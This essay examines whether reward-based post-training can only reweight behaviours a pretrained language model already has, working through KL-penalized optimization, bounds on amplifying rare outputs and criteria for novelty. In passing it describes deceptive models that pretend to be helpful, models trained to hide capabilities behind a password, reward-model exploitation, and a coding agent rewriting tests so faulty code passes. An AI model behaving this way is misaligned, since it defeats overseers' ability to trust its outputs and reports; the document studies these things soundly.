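# Can reward training only reweight what a pretrained language model already does?

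## What does it mean to say that post-training only reweights?

Developers make an AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude in two phases. During pretraining, a neural network learns to predict text, much of it from the internet. During post-training, developers adjust the same network so that it answers questions, follows instructions, refuses some requests and works through problems. The reweighting claim is that post-training only changes how often the model does things the pretrained network could already do. Part of the claim is a theorem about the ideal outcome of one common training method. The rest is an inference from that theorem to the networks developers actually train, and researchers disagree about that inference.

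### From predicting text to earning a reward

A language model is a probability distribution over pieces of text. The network takes in the tokens (words or fragments of words) so far and outputs a probability for each token that could come next. Multiplying these probabilities for every token in an answer gives the probability of that answer. A program generates text by sampling one token at a time from the network's probabilities, so the same prompt can yield different answers. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) describes pretraining as adjusting the network's parameters to raise the probability of the texts in a very large collection. The resulting model, before any further training, is the base model, and π₀(y|x) denotes the probability that it gives answer y to prompt x.

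A base model imitates whatever its training text contains. Korbak lists insults, leaked personal data and invented facts among the results. Developers therefore train the model further to reduce such outputs. The RLHF Book lecture *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* divides this post-training into instruction tuning, preference tuning and training on verifiable tasks. Instruction tuning is supervised, meaning that the model learns to imitate example answers.

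Preference tuning usually means reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which answer in a pair a person would prefer. It outputs a number, the reward r(x, y). The language model then generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Comparisons are useful because people can judge many things that they could not write down as an exact rule. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with an automatic check, such as whether the final number is right or whether a program passes its tests. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) links the reasoning models of 2024 to 2026, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, to verifiable rewards.

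Reward alone is a poor training target. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) points out that a model that perfectly maximizes expected reward, with no other objective, produces only the highest-scoring text, or only the texts that tie for the top score. The forum version of the paper, *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*, reproduces an experiment in which a model earned a reward of 1 for any text containing the word "Paris" and 0 otherwise. The model ended up producing the word as often as it could, even though one mention was enough for full reward.

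The usual remedy is to charge a price for moving away from the starting model. The measure of movement is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y|x) · log[ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ], summed over all answers y

For each answer, take the logarithm of the ratio between its new and its old probability, then average over the answers that the new model gives. Identical models have a divergence of zero. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat: a model that turns an answer with a base probability of 30% into a certainty has moved log(1/0.3), or about 1.2 nats. Training then aims to maximise expected reward minus β times this divergence:

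J(π) = E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The KL coefficient β sets how much reward is subtracted for each nat of KL divergence from the starting model, so a smaller β penalizes the same divergence less. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces this objective to work on optimal control by Kappen in 2005 and Todorov in 2007, which Ziegler and colleagues applied to fine-tuning language models in 2019.

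### The optimum is a tilted base model

For any bounded reward and any β above zero, exactly one distribution maximises this objective:

π∗(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

The new probability of each answer is proportional to its base probability times exp(r/β), where r is the answer's reward. Dividing these products by their sum over all answers, Z(x), makes the new probabilities add up to one.

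The result is often called the tilted posterior. In Bayes' rule, the posterior is the probability of a hypothesis after some evidence, and it is proportional to the hypothesis's prior probability times the likelihood of the evidence. Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula this way, with the base model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. Suppose the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive, and β is 1. Then π∗ is the base model's distribution over texts, conditional on the text being inoffensive.

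Suppose a prompt asks for the capital of Australia, and the base model can give only three answers. The right answer gets a reward of 1, the wrong one gets 0, and an admission of not knowing gets 0.5.

| Answer | Base probability | Reward | exp(r/β), β = 0.5 | Product | Optimum, β = 0.5 | Optimum, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.60 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.600 | 0.19 | 0.0001 |
| Canberra | 0.30 | 1 | 7.39 | 2.217 | 0.72 | 0.998 |
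| I don't know | 0.10 | 0.5 | 2.72 | 0.272 | 0.09 | 0.002 |

At β = 0.5, the products add up to Z = 3.089. The odds of Canberra against Sydney rise by a factor of exp(2) ≈ 7.39, from 1:2 to about 3.7:1. "I don't know" has a positive reward but becomes slightly less likely, because its factor of 2.72 is below Z, the average factor under the base model. Only relative rewards matter, so adding 10 to every reward would not change the probabilities. Lowering β to 0.1 makes the correct answer nearly certain.

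The tilted model at β = 0.5 has an expected reward of 0.76 and a penalty of about 0.20 for moving away from the base model, which leaves 0.56. A model that always answers Canberra has a reward of 1 and a penalty of 0.60, which leaves 0.40. The unchanged base model has an expected reward of 0.35 and no penalty.

Nothing else does better either, and the reason is short. Solve the formula for the reward, substitute the result into the objective, and the objective becomes

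J(π) = β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π∗)

The first term does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so J is largest when π equals π∗. Korbak and colleagues write this out for β = 1, and rescaling the reward covers other values of β. In the Australian example, β log Z is 0.56, the score the tilted model reached.

One can sample from π∗ without changing the base model's parameters, by drawing many answers from the base model and keeping each with a probability proportional to exp(r/β). Hwang, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Monte Carlo*, built a working system on this equivalence. They ran several copies of a fixed model through tasks such as online shopping and simulated science experiments. A learned value function predicted how much more reward each run would collect, and at intervals the system dropped weak runs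 and duplicated strong ones. On those tasks, given enough computation at run time, this selection outperformed GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that does change the parameters. However, the method is meant for finished commercial models that outsiders can only query, so we can't learn much from it about what a base model contains.

The starting model in the formula is often not the base model either. In RLHF, it is usually the model after supervised fine-tuning, according to the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026). Supervised fine-tuning trains the network towards supplied demonstrations and need not follow the tilting formula. The theorem therefore covers only the later reward-training stage, and the starting model for that stage already includes anything the demonstrations added.

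Some researchers also doubt that the penalty is as principled as this reading suggests. In the comments under *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*, one reader argued that training should often converge on a single best answer, and that staying near the original distribution "feels like more of a hack". Another replied that it seemed very important for RLHF to correspond to a conditional of the original model. Human feedback on hard questions may never be good enough to optimise without restraint, in which case staying close to existing text would protect against exploiting errors in the feedback. The two disagree about whether the tilt is desirable, which doesn't affect the algebra. The disagreement still matters for the reweighting claim, because a developer who considers the penalty a hack may drop it, and the formula no longer applies at β = 0.

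### Characters as well as answers

The claim applies to characters as well as to single answers. Pretraining text comes from many writers and describes many people, real and invented. A network that predicts this text well must be able to continue it in any of their voices. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a base model completing a story in which Linda asks David for a job reference, unaware that he wants the same job, and David writes a lukewarm one. Continuing that story sensibly is hard without some representation of what David wants. A character that a language model can simulate, with traits that predict its behavior across situations, is called a persona. Older texts often call it a "simulacrum".

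The helpful assistant can be one more persona. In 2021, Askell and colleagues got a rudimentary assistant from a base model, with no post-training, by putting fourteen sample conversations in the prompt. This suggests that the Bayesian reading could apply to personas as well as answers. In *The persona selection model*, pretraining supplies a distribution over personas, and post-training updates it.

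### The claim in three steps

Put together, the argument runs as follows.

1. The exact optimum of training with a reward and a KL penalty is a tilt: the base model's distribution multiplied by an exponential of the reward.
2. A tilt cannot leave the base model's support, which is the set of outputs to which the base model gives a probability above zero. An answer that starts at zero stays at zero, whatever its reward.
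3. Therefore training selects among behaviors and personas that the base model already had, and creates none.

Mathematically, it is settled that the optimum is a tilt. The algebra also proves the statement about support (the support theorem), but its practical force depends on whether a real network ever gives an answer a probability of exactly zero. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) concede in *The Invisible Leash?* that an ordinary network gives every finite answer some probability. The argument depends mostly on the word "therefore", which extends the conclusion beyond what the algebra shows, from single answers to behaviors and characters, and from an ideal optimum to whatever network a finite training run produces.

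People argue about this most in research on reasoning models. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reports that base models already produce correct solutions if one samples 128 or 1,024 answers per question, which suggests that RLVR mainly makes existing solutions more frequent. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues instead that training on sub-tasks a model can already solve builds reasoning paths that were absent before. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (October 2026) still describes the question as open.

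If the claim is right, no amount of reward could teach a model a skill that pretraining had left out. As an extreme example, Wu and colleagues think it unlikely that RLVR, as it stands, could unlock advanced reasoning in GPT-2, a small model from 2019. Nor could a harmful character arise from the reward alone. It would have to be in the base model already, where developers could look for it before post-training starts. But because exp(r/β) is positive for every finite reward, a tilt could only lower an unwanted persona's probability, not remove the persona entirely.

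Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) posed the safety version of this question in *Conditioning Predictive Models*. Their "RLHF conditioning hypothesis" is that RLHF restricts a predictive model to some condition, as a prompt does, rather than producing something else, such as an agent that pursues reward for its own ends. If the hypothesis holds, developers can pick a condition they believe is safe and shape the reward to obtain it. If training has produced an agent, changing the condition does not ensure safety, and the agent may be deceptive. Hubinger and colleagues judged the hypothesis plausible but uncertain, and pointed out that even if it is true, a reward for helpfulness is equally consistent with the conditions "This is a very helpful AI" and "This is an AI pretending to be helpful".

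## How far can the exact optimum raise a rare behavior?

An ordinary network gives every finite answer a probability above zero, so whether the exact optimum can make a rare answer common depends largely on how much the tilt can multiply a very small probability. For a reward with fixed limits, the maximum multiplier grows exponentially with the reward range divided by β, and it is enormous at the β values in recent papers.

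A behavior here is any set A of possible answers to a prompt, such as all correct proofs or all answers containing an insult. Its probability is the sum of the probabilities of the answers in A, written π₀(A) for the base model and π∗(A) for the tilted model.

### Upper limits for a bounded reward

Suppose every reward lies between a lowest and a highest value that are R apart. In the odds of A, which are π(A) / (1 − π(A)), Z cancels and only the factors exp(r/β) remain. No answer inside A has a factor above the highest one, and no answer outside A has a factor below the lowest one, so

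π∗(A) / (1 − π∗(A)) ≤ exp(R/β) · π₀(A) / (1 − π₀(A))

The two sides are equal when every answer in A earns the highest reward and every other answer earns the lowest. Halving β squares the multiplier. For R = 1, the multiplier is about 7 at β = 0.5, 22,000 at β = 0.1 and 485 million at β = 0.05.

A sharper limit takes account of how well the base model already scores. Z is the base model's average of exp(r/β). Because the exponential curve bends upwards, the average of the exponentials is at least the exponential of the average (Jensen's inequality), so Z is at least exp(r̄/β), where r̄ is the base model's mean reward. If r_A is the highest reward in A, then

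π∗(A) / π₀(A) ≤ exp( (r_A − r̄)/β )

A behavior whose best answer scores below the base model's average reward must become rarer. If that average is already high, there is also little room for any behavior to become more common. At β = 0.1 and an average reward of 0.7, an answer with a reward of 1 can become at most about 20 times as likely.

### Right-or-wrong rewards

With an automatic check, a correct answer earns 1 and any other answer earns 0. If the base model answers correctly with probability c, the tilted model does so with probability

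c∗ = c · exp(1/β) / (1 − c + c · exp(1/β))

| Base probability c | β = 1 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.7% | 60% | 99.6% | >99.99% | >99.99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.03% | 1.5% | 69% | >99.99% | >99.99% |
| 1 in a million | 0.0003% | 0.015% | 2.2% | 99.8% | >99.99% |
| 1 in a billion | <0.0001% | <0.0001% | 0.002% | 33% | 98.6% |
| 1 in a trillion | <0.0001% | <0.0001% | <0.0001% | 0.05% | 6.7% |

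A one-in-a-million answer is still unusual at β = 0.1 and nearly certain at β = 0.05. It reaches even odds when the reward gap satisfies

R = β · log( (1 − c)/c )

For a behavior with probability one in a million, the logarithm is 13.8, so at β = 0.04 a reward gap of 0.55 is enough to give it even odds. Rarity affects the required R/β only through this logarithm, so making the behavior a thousand times rarer raises that requirement by just 6.9.

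*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* solves the formula for the β that yields a chosen success rate. For 90% correct answers, β should be 0.45 if the base model is right half the time, 0.23 if it is right 10% of the time, and 0.062 if it is right one time in a million. A single β therefore has very different effects on easy and hard questions within one training run.

The effect of the penalty coefficient also depends on the scale of the rewards, so *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) defines β as the coefficient divided by the reward scale. Doubling every reward without changing the coefficient halves β.

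### The price in nats

A limit also follows from the KL divergence alone, whatever the reward was. Sort all answers into two groups, those in A and those outside it. The total divergence between two models equals the divergence between their group probabilities plus the average divergence within the groups. The second part cannot be negative. Raising A from probability p to probability q therefore costs at least

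q · log(q/p) + (1 − q) · log( (1 − q)/(1 − p) )

This is a case of the data processing inequality, by which merging outcomes never increases a KL divergence. Raising a one-in-a-million behavior to 50% requires a divergence of at least 6.2 nats, and making it certain requires at least 13.8. Raising it to 1% can take as little as 0.08 nats. A small divergence is therefore weak evidence of safety, because it allows a harmful behavior to become ten thousand times more common.

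With a right-or-wrong reward, the exact optimum has only this minimum KL divergence from the base model. Wu and colleagues show that it multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, so the relative probabilities among correct answers and among wrong answers stay the same. However small β becomes, the divergence never exceeds −log c, which is 2.3 nats for a question that the base model answers correctly 10% of the time. If a trained model has diverged by 50 nats on that question, training has done something besides reweighting right and wrong answers.

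If the reward varies by at most R, the optimum's divergence from the base model is at most R/β. The base model has zero penalty, and the optimum must score at least as well, so the optimum's penalty cannot exceed its gain in reward. That penalty is β times the divergence, and the gain is at most R. At β = 0.04 and R = 1, the divergence is at most 25 nats for a whole answer.

Long answers can use up such a budget quickly because divergence adds up across tokens. A style that adds 0.5 nats of divergence per token adds 250 nats over 500 tokens. At β = 0.04 the penalty would be 10, too large for a reward of at most 1 to offset. The reward can exceed the penalty only when β is below 0.004.

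*On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) contains a general bound with the same dependence on length. The best score with the penalty is within β · H · log(1/p_min) of the best score without it, where H is the maximum number of remaining steps and p_min is the smallest probability the reference model gives to any available step. For 500 steps, a p_min of one in a million and β = 0.001, the bound is 6.9, which is too loose to be useful for a reward between 0 and 1.

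A lasting style doesn't always require this much divergence from the base model, however. Suppose that one in a million of the base model's answers comes from a character who writes in the style throughout. The tilted model can select that character with a total divergence of at most 13.8 nats, whether the answer has 50 tokens or 5,000. Most of this divergence occurs in the early tokens, because once they have established the character, the base model continues in the style. The 250-nat style requires more because the base model would keep dropping it, so training has to raise its probability again at nearly every token. The exact optimum can therefore need far less divergence to adopt a whole character from the base model than to add one persistent habit.

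### Effective support

Exact support includes answers so improbable that nobody will ever see them. Effective support includes only behaviors whose probability exceeds a stated threshold ε. With a right-or-wrong reward, tilting lifts correct answers above the threshold if

c > ε / ( ε + (1 − ε) · exp(1/β) )

The exact support does not change, but for a small threshold ε, the base probability that correct answers need to enter the effective support falls by a factor of about exp(1/β). With a threshold of one in a thousand, they need a base probability above about one in 22 million at β = 0.1, or one in 485 billion at β = 0.05.

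Wu and colleagues prove that this ideal update never pushes correct answers below any threshold and never lowers the chance of at least one success in k attempts. But unrewarded behaviors can fall below a threshold. If correct answers start at one in a million and β is 0.05, Z is about 486, so a wrong answer that used to appear 5% of the time now appears 0.01% of the time, below the one-in-a-thousand threshold.

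These calculations make it harder to show that training created a behavior, because reweighting alone can make a solution routine even if it was never observed before training. In their mathematics tests, Wu and colleagues drew up to 8,192 answers per question. That many draws would miss a one-in-a-million solution more than 99% of the time, yet the exact optimum at β = 0.05 produces it almost every time.

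### Rewards with no upper limit

A right-or-wrong check has a maximum reward, but most learned reward models can in principle output any number, as Mroueh (2024) notes in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*. With an unbounded reward, the exact optimum may not exist, because it requires the average of exp(r/β) under the base model to be finite (*Exponential families from a single KL identity*, 2026).

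Heavy-tailed rewards violate the condition at every β. A reward is heavy-tailed if its probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the average reward can then be made arbitrarily high with an arbitrarily small KL divergence. The proof raises the total probability of answers scoring above a high threshold t to k/t, where k is any fixed positive number, and scales the others down evenly. The high-scoring answers then contribute at least k to the average reward. The divergence is roughly k/t times the logarithm of how much more likely those answers have become. For a heavy tail, that logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks towards zero as t rises.

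For example, suppose the base model's chance of getting a reward above t is 1/t³ for every t above 1. Raising the chance of a reward above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1% adds about 15 to the average reward, with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats from the base model. Raising the chance of a reward above a million to one in 100,000 also adds about 15, but with a KL divergence of only 0.0003 nats.

The result is different for lighter tails. Mroueh shows that if rewards under the base model have tails no heavier than those of a bell curve with standard deviation σ, average reward can rise by at most σ · √(2 · KL). With σ = 1, the largest possible gain is 0.55 at 0.15 nats and about 0.02 at 0.0003 nats. A better training algorithm cannot exceed this bound for a given KL, because the bound depends only on the base model's rewards.

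The danger comes from errors in the reward. Kwa and colleagues treat the score as the sum of an answer's true value and an error. If the error is heavy-tailed and the true value is not, some models that barely diverge from the base model have an arbitrarily high average score but no more true value than the base model. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Such a model would behave normally nearly all the time and occasionally produce an answer that the reward model greatly overrates. If the error and the true value are instead light-tailed and independent, and the true value has no upper limit, the optimum's true value grows without limit as β falls.

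Their experiments found little sign of heavy tails in two open reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. When they used Starling to score 16,000 texts from the chat model Llama 7B-chat, the scores looked approximately normal. Scores for random tokens were harder to interpret. They also ran an optimizer to search for token sequences that Starling overrates. Producing the best of these sequences 1% of the time would take 13.35 nats but raise the average score by less than 0.03.

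That is reassuring about these two models, but less so about reward models in general. The search covered a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, and Kwa and colleagues doubt that error and true value are independent in practice. Because the tails they measured were light, they suspect that this dependence explains an earlier finding by Gao and colleagues that too much optimization against a reward model lowers true quality. The theorem shows only that bad models with low divergence exist, and training may well not find them. A bounded reward rules out the catastrophic case, though a checker with a bug can still give a wrong answer a reward of 1.

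### Selecting the best of n answers

Best-of-n sampling, a simpler way to amplify rare behavior, draws n answers from the base model and keeps the one with the highest reward. The winner has to be among the n draws, so no behavior can become more than n times as likely. A thousand draws can raise a one-in-a-million behavior to one in a thousand at most. Matching the factor of 22,000 that the tilt reaches at β = 0.1 would take at least 22,000 draws per answer.

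Many papers give the divergence of best-of-n from the base model as log n − (n − 1)/n. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) showed in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this is only an upper bound. In their example, a model gives two answers equally often and one of them is better. The true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, which is what it would be if the better answer were certain, but the formula gives 5.9 nats at n = 1,000. The formula is accurate when every answer is so improbable that n draws rarely contain a repeat.

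Right-or-wrong rewards produce an equally large gap. Raising a one-in-a-million solution to a 50% chance takes about 693,000 draws, for which the formula gives a KL divergence of 12.4 nats. If the program breaks ties at random, the true divergence is 6.2 nats, the same as for the tilt.

Mroueh compared best-of-n with the tilted model for bounded rewards. When n equals the exponential of the allowed divergence, his bound on their difference includes a term that shrinks as that divergence grows. It also includes a term that grows exponentially with the reward range divided by β, so the bound is loose for strong tilts.

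### β in recent training runs

Reported values of β differ by a factor of several hundred, and some runs set it to 0, which removes the penalty. *Few-Shot Vision-Language Reasoning for Satellite Imagery via Verifiable Rewards* (2025) gives 0.04 as the original default for GRPO and compares it with 0.001, which scored slightly higher on three of four measures. *Where to Look* (2026), which studies models that must move to a target viewpoint, reports runs with 0.05 and 0.01. *AGPO* (2026) compares 0.001, 0.0005 and 0 on a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters. *iGRPO* (2026) reports little difference between 0.001, 0.0001 and 0, and uses 0. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026), Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues also trained without a penalty.

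The table shows how far the exact optimum could raise a rare behavior at these settings if rewards ranged from 0 to 1 and β applied to whole answers.

| β | Experiment | Largest multiplier of the odds | Base probability that rises to 50% | Largest divergence, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | *Where to Look* | 5 × 10⁸ | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 20 |
| 0.04 | *Few-Shot Vision-Language Reasoning for Satellite Imagery via Verifiable Rewards* | 7 × 10¹⁰ | 1 × 10⁻¹¹ | 25 |
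| 0.01 | *Where to Look* | 3 × 10⁴³ | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 100 |
| 0.001 | *AGPO*, *iGRPO* | 2 × 10⁴³⁴ | 5 × 10⁻⁴³⁵ | 1,000 |
| 0.0001 | *iGRPO* | 9 × 10⁴³⁴² | 1 × 10⁻⁴³⁴³ | 10,000 |

The overrated token sequence from the Starling experiment illustrates the last rows. Its log-probability under Llama 2-chat was about −1,340 nats, or roughly −10 for each of its 133 tokens. If a checker gave a reward of 1 for that sequence and 0 for everything else, the exact optimum would produce it more than half the time at any β below about 0.00075. The bound rules out very little when β is that small.

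A run's tilt can also be stronger than its nominal β implies. GRPO commonly divides each reward by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group of attempts, as the baseline in *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) does. If right answers score 1 and wrong answers score 0, this widens the gap between them to at least 2. When one attempt in a hundred succeeds, the gap is about 10, and a β of 0.04 acts more like 0.004. The scaling changes as the model improves, so no single tilt describes such a run. The penalty's units also matter. Kwa and colleagues define it as an average over tokens, so for a 500-token answer it is 500 times smaller than the whole-answer divergence in the table.

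Some developers also periodically replace the reference model with the current model, so each new round tilts a distribution that the previous round already tilted. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that if every round reaches its optimum, the result after i rounds is the same as using β/i with the original reference. Two rounds at β = 0.1 are therefore equivalent to one at 0.05, and the second round raises the probability of the one-in-a-million answer from 2.2% to 99.8%. The baseline in *Target Policy Optimization* penalizes distance only from the model that generated the latest batch of answers, so its β of 0.04 doesn't limit the total distance from the starting point.

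Actual scores fall far short of what the formula allows. At β = 0.001, the model in *AGPO* solved 76.3% of MATH benchmark problems on a single attempt and 96.3% within 256 attempts. The exact optimum would correctly answer, on the first attempt, nearly every question that the base model had a realistic chance of solving. The comparison is loose because the formula applies to the training questions, while these scores are from a benchmark. Still, removing the penalty raised the single-attempt score only to 77.2%, so the penalty did not cause the shortfall.

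## What should count as a new behavior?

Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained a model to answer questions by searching short collections of paragraphs. They concluded that reinforcement learning had taught the model new capabilities and also that it had reweighted strategies the starting model already used. Both can be true, because the first conclusion is about which questions the model can answer and the second is about how it answers them. They counted a question as newly solvable if the trained model answered it correctly at least once in 64 attempts and the starting model never did. A model can already use a strategy that has never led it to the right answer on a particular question.

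Much of the dispute about reweighting comes from researchers using different criteria for calling a behavior new. They can agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether training created anything.

### Zero probability and low probability

The strictest criterion counts a behavior as new only if the base model gave it a probability of exactly zero. This criterion requires no arbitrary cutoff, and the theorem about the exact optimum holds for this sense of "new". But ordinary networks never assign a probability of exactly zero, so no training could produce anything new by this criterion. Li and Liu (2026) reject it for that reason in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*.

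Zhai and colleagues' formal definition has the same problem. It places a question outside a model's capability boundary only if the model would fail even with unlimited attempts. An ordinary network gives every possible answer some chance above zero, so every question would already be within its boundary. The chance can be exactly zero when a sampling program discards unlikely tokens, so Wu and colleagues define a model's success rate under stated sampling settings. But changing one of those settings could make a behavior "new" without any training.

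The practical alternative is to set a threshold and call a behavior new if it was outside the base model's effective support but is inside the trained model's. This matches what users see, but someone has to choose the threshold, and published choices differ widely. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) allows 256 attempts per question, while Wu and colleagues allow up to 16,384 on some puzzles. At 95% confidence, a model that fails every attempt could still have a true success rate as high as 4.6% after 64 attempts, 1.2% after 256 or 0.04% after 8,192, so a behavior that counts as new after 64 failed attempts may be one the base model shows one time in 25.

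Chance also moves questions across such a boundary. As a control, Zhai and colleagues included 100 mathematics problems on which the model could not search and had not trained. The trained model gained three of these and lost three. On 100 questions that required two dependent searches, it gained five and lost one. If gains and losses were equally likely, six changes would split at least this unevenly about 22% of the time, so the result is weak evidence of new capability even by their own threshold.

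*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) starts with problems that the base model failed in all 256 attempts and finds that some become solvable during training. It describes them as problems the base model "cannot reach at all", which is too strong. A model with a 1-in-500 chance of solving a problem on each attempt fails all 256 attempts about 60% of the time. Another 256 attempts by the same model would therefore solve the problem about 40% of the time. Separating the effect of training from chance requires comparing the trained model with a second batch of attempts from the base model.

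Lucky guesses are another difficulty, especially when the answer is a small whole number. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* handles them with two success-rate thresholds, a low one for near-impossible tasks and a high one for tasks the model solves reliably. A model gains a capability when its success rate on a task rises from below the low threshold to above the high one. This excludes flukes but leaves a wide range between the thresholds. A rise from 1% to 90% may not count as a new capability, because 1% may already be above the low threshold.

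### Unseen is different from improbable

How likely the base model was to write something is a separate question from whether it was in the training text, though people often confuse the two. There are about 10⁴⁰ pairs of twenty-digit numbers, so the training text almost certainly lacks the sum of any particular pair, yet a model that can add will probably give the right answer. Conversely, a sentence that appeared once among trillions of words may be an unlikely continuation of almost any prompt.

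Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives a much harder example. The research organization tested AI systems on 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were unresolved in August 2026. The systems had to write a proof or disproof in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step. In the official run, which allowed one attempt per problem, a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems and the other systems solved none. Epoch AI then made more attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups. Over all attempts, Astra disproved problem 74 in six out of six and proved problem 126 in four out of four. It solved three other problems in a third to a half of its attempts, and none of the rest.

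Nobody knew a solution to any of these problems in August. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the latest published knowledge cutoff of any model tested was June 2026. Astra therefore had no proof to copy, yet it was likely to solve problem 74 when asked. If the six attempts had been independent and identical, six successes would put the success rate above 60% at 95% confidence.

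However, that rate is for a whole system, which could spend many hours on an attempt using a proof checker, helper agents and an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. We also can't learn anything about Astra's base model from it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the combination of pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment work. Outsiders can't sample the base model of a closed system like this one, so they can't find out whether the disproof was already likely before post-training. Marks and colleagues work at Anthropic, which made Claude Sonnet 4.5, so they could print a story completion from its base model in *The persona selection model*.

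### What prompts and filters can bring out

Under another criterion, a behavior is new if no prompt can get it from the base model. The argument for this criterion is that a prompt leaves the parameters unchanged, so whatever it brings out did not need training. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) makes nearly the same distinction. It defines a capability as behavior that persists across similar questions and prompts. A capability is latent if prompting or steering (adjusting the network's internal activity) can bring it out, and absent if the model needs explicit training to acquire it.

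But failing to find a prompt that produces a behavior is weak evidence that the model can't do it. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) trained models to hide a capability unless the user gave a password, then tried to recover it without the password. They report that fine-tuning worked best, examples in the prompt worked fairly well, and steering was ineffective. A researcher who tried only steering would have wrongly concluded that the models lacked the capability. A successful prompt can also mislead, because a long enough prompt can teach the model something new. If the prompt contains a full solution method, the model's success may come from the prompt rather than from pretraining.

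Filtering tests for new behavior without requiring a search for a clever prompt. We draw many answers from the base model, keep those that pass a check, and call a behavior new only if this procedure cannot produce it. This criterion closely fits the reweighting claim because the exact optimum of reward training is a filtered version of the base model. If the base model solves a puzzle once in 10,000 tries, 30,000 draws give a 95% chance of at least one solution.

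Filtering a model's outputs for correct answers adds information. A program that types random characters will eventually type any short proof, and a perfect checker will find it, but nobody would say that the program could prove theorems. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) measures how much a little outside information can help. A small model improved its answers by asking a stronger model yes/no questions. With ten answers or fewer, it closed 23–72% of the performance gap between them on easier benchmarks and 7–38% on harder ones. Ten yes/no answers supply at most 10 bits, enough to pick one option out of 1,024. A checker that picks one answer out of 10,000 supplies about 13 bits, so the base model alone doesn't account for a success found this way.

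### Combinations, mechanisms and dispositions

People call a recipe new even when all its ingredients are familiar. By the same standard, a model does something new when it combines known parts in a way it did not before. Applied carelessly, this standard makes every sentence new, since every sentence combines known words. Anyone using it therefore has to specify what the parts are and which ways of combining them the base model already had.

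Small changes in reliability make this hard to judge. If a model gets each step right 90% of the time, and errors are independent, it completes a fifty-step solution about once in 200 tries. At 99% per step, it completes the solution 61% of the time. The trained model now regularly finishes solutions it rarely finished before, although each step has only become more reliable. Controlled experiments on composition can help because researchers know which combinations the model trained on.

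A network might also compute the same answers as before in a different way. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) looked for new mechanisms by tracking features, which are recurring patterns in a network's internal activity. It scored each feature for its role in reasoning. Thirteen features had scores indistinguishable from zero in the first few checkpoints of reinforcement learning and clearly positive scores by the end. The paper concludes that training appears to have built these reasoning behaviors from scratch.

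But a score near zero doesn't show that the feature was absent. The feature may already have served another purpose, or the score may have been too noisy to detect a weak role. Results also depend on the tools. *The persona selection model* cites evidence that feature-finding networks trained on a base model usually still work on its post-trained version. This suggests extensive reuse, but such a comparison could miss a small new mechanism. If a new mechanism leaves the model's answers unchanged, users have little reason to call the behavior new.

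For questions of character, the most useful criterion is whether training gave the model a new disposition, meaning behavior that carries over to situations outside the training set. A developer wants to know whether a model that refused one dangerous request will refuse a differently worded one. Similarly, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) first examines whether reward training widens or narrows the set of problems a model can solve, then uses transfer as a second test of whether general capability has changed. It cites cases where reward training improved scores through superficial shortcuts, and others where reasoning learned on checkable problems helped much less with general questions.

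A base model's disposition depends on its prompt. It continues a villain's speech in the villain's voice, and it answers helpfully after sample conversations with a helpful assistant. Training makes helpfulness the default, which is new, but a prompt could already produce it. Calling the trained model's helpfulness simply new therefore requires deciding which prompt represents the base model's normal state.

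### The level of description changes the verdict

Suppose a trained coding agent rewrites the tests so that its faulty program passes. We can describe this behavior as a string (the exact commands), an act (editing the tests), a strategy (satisfying the check instead of doing the task), a skill (finding weaknesses in automatic checks) or a character (an assistant that cheats).

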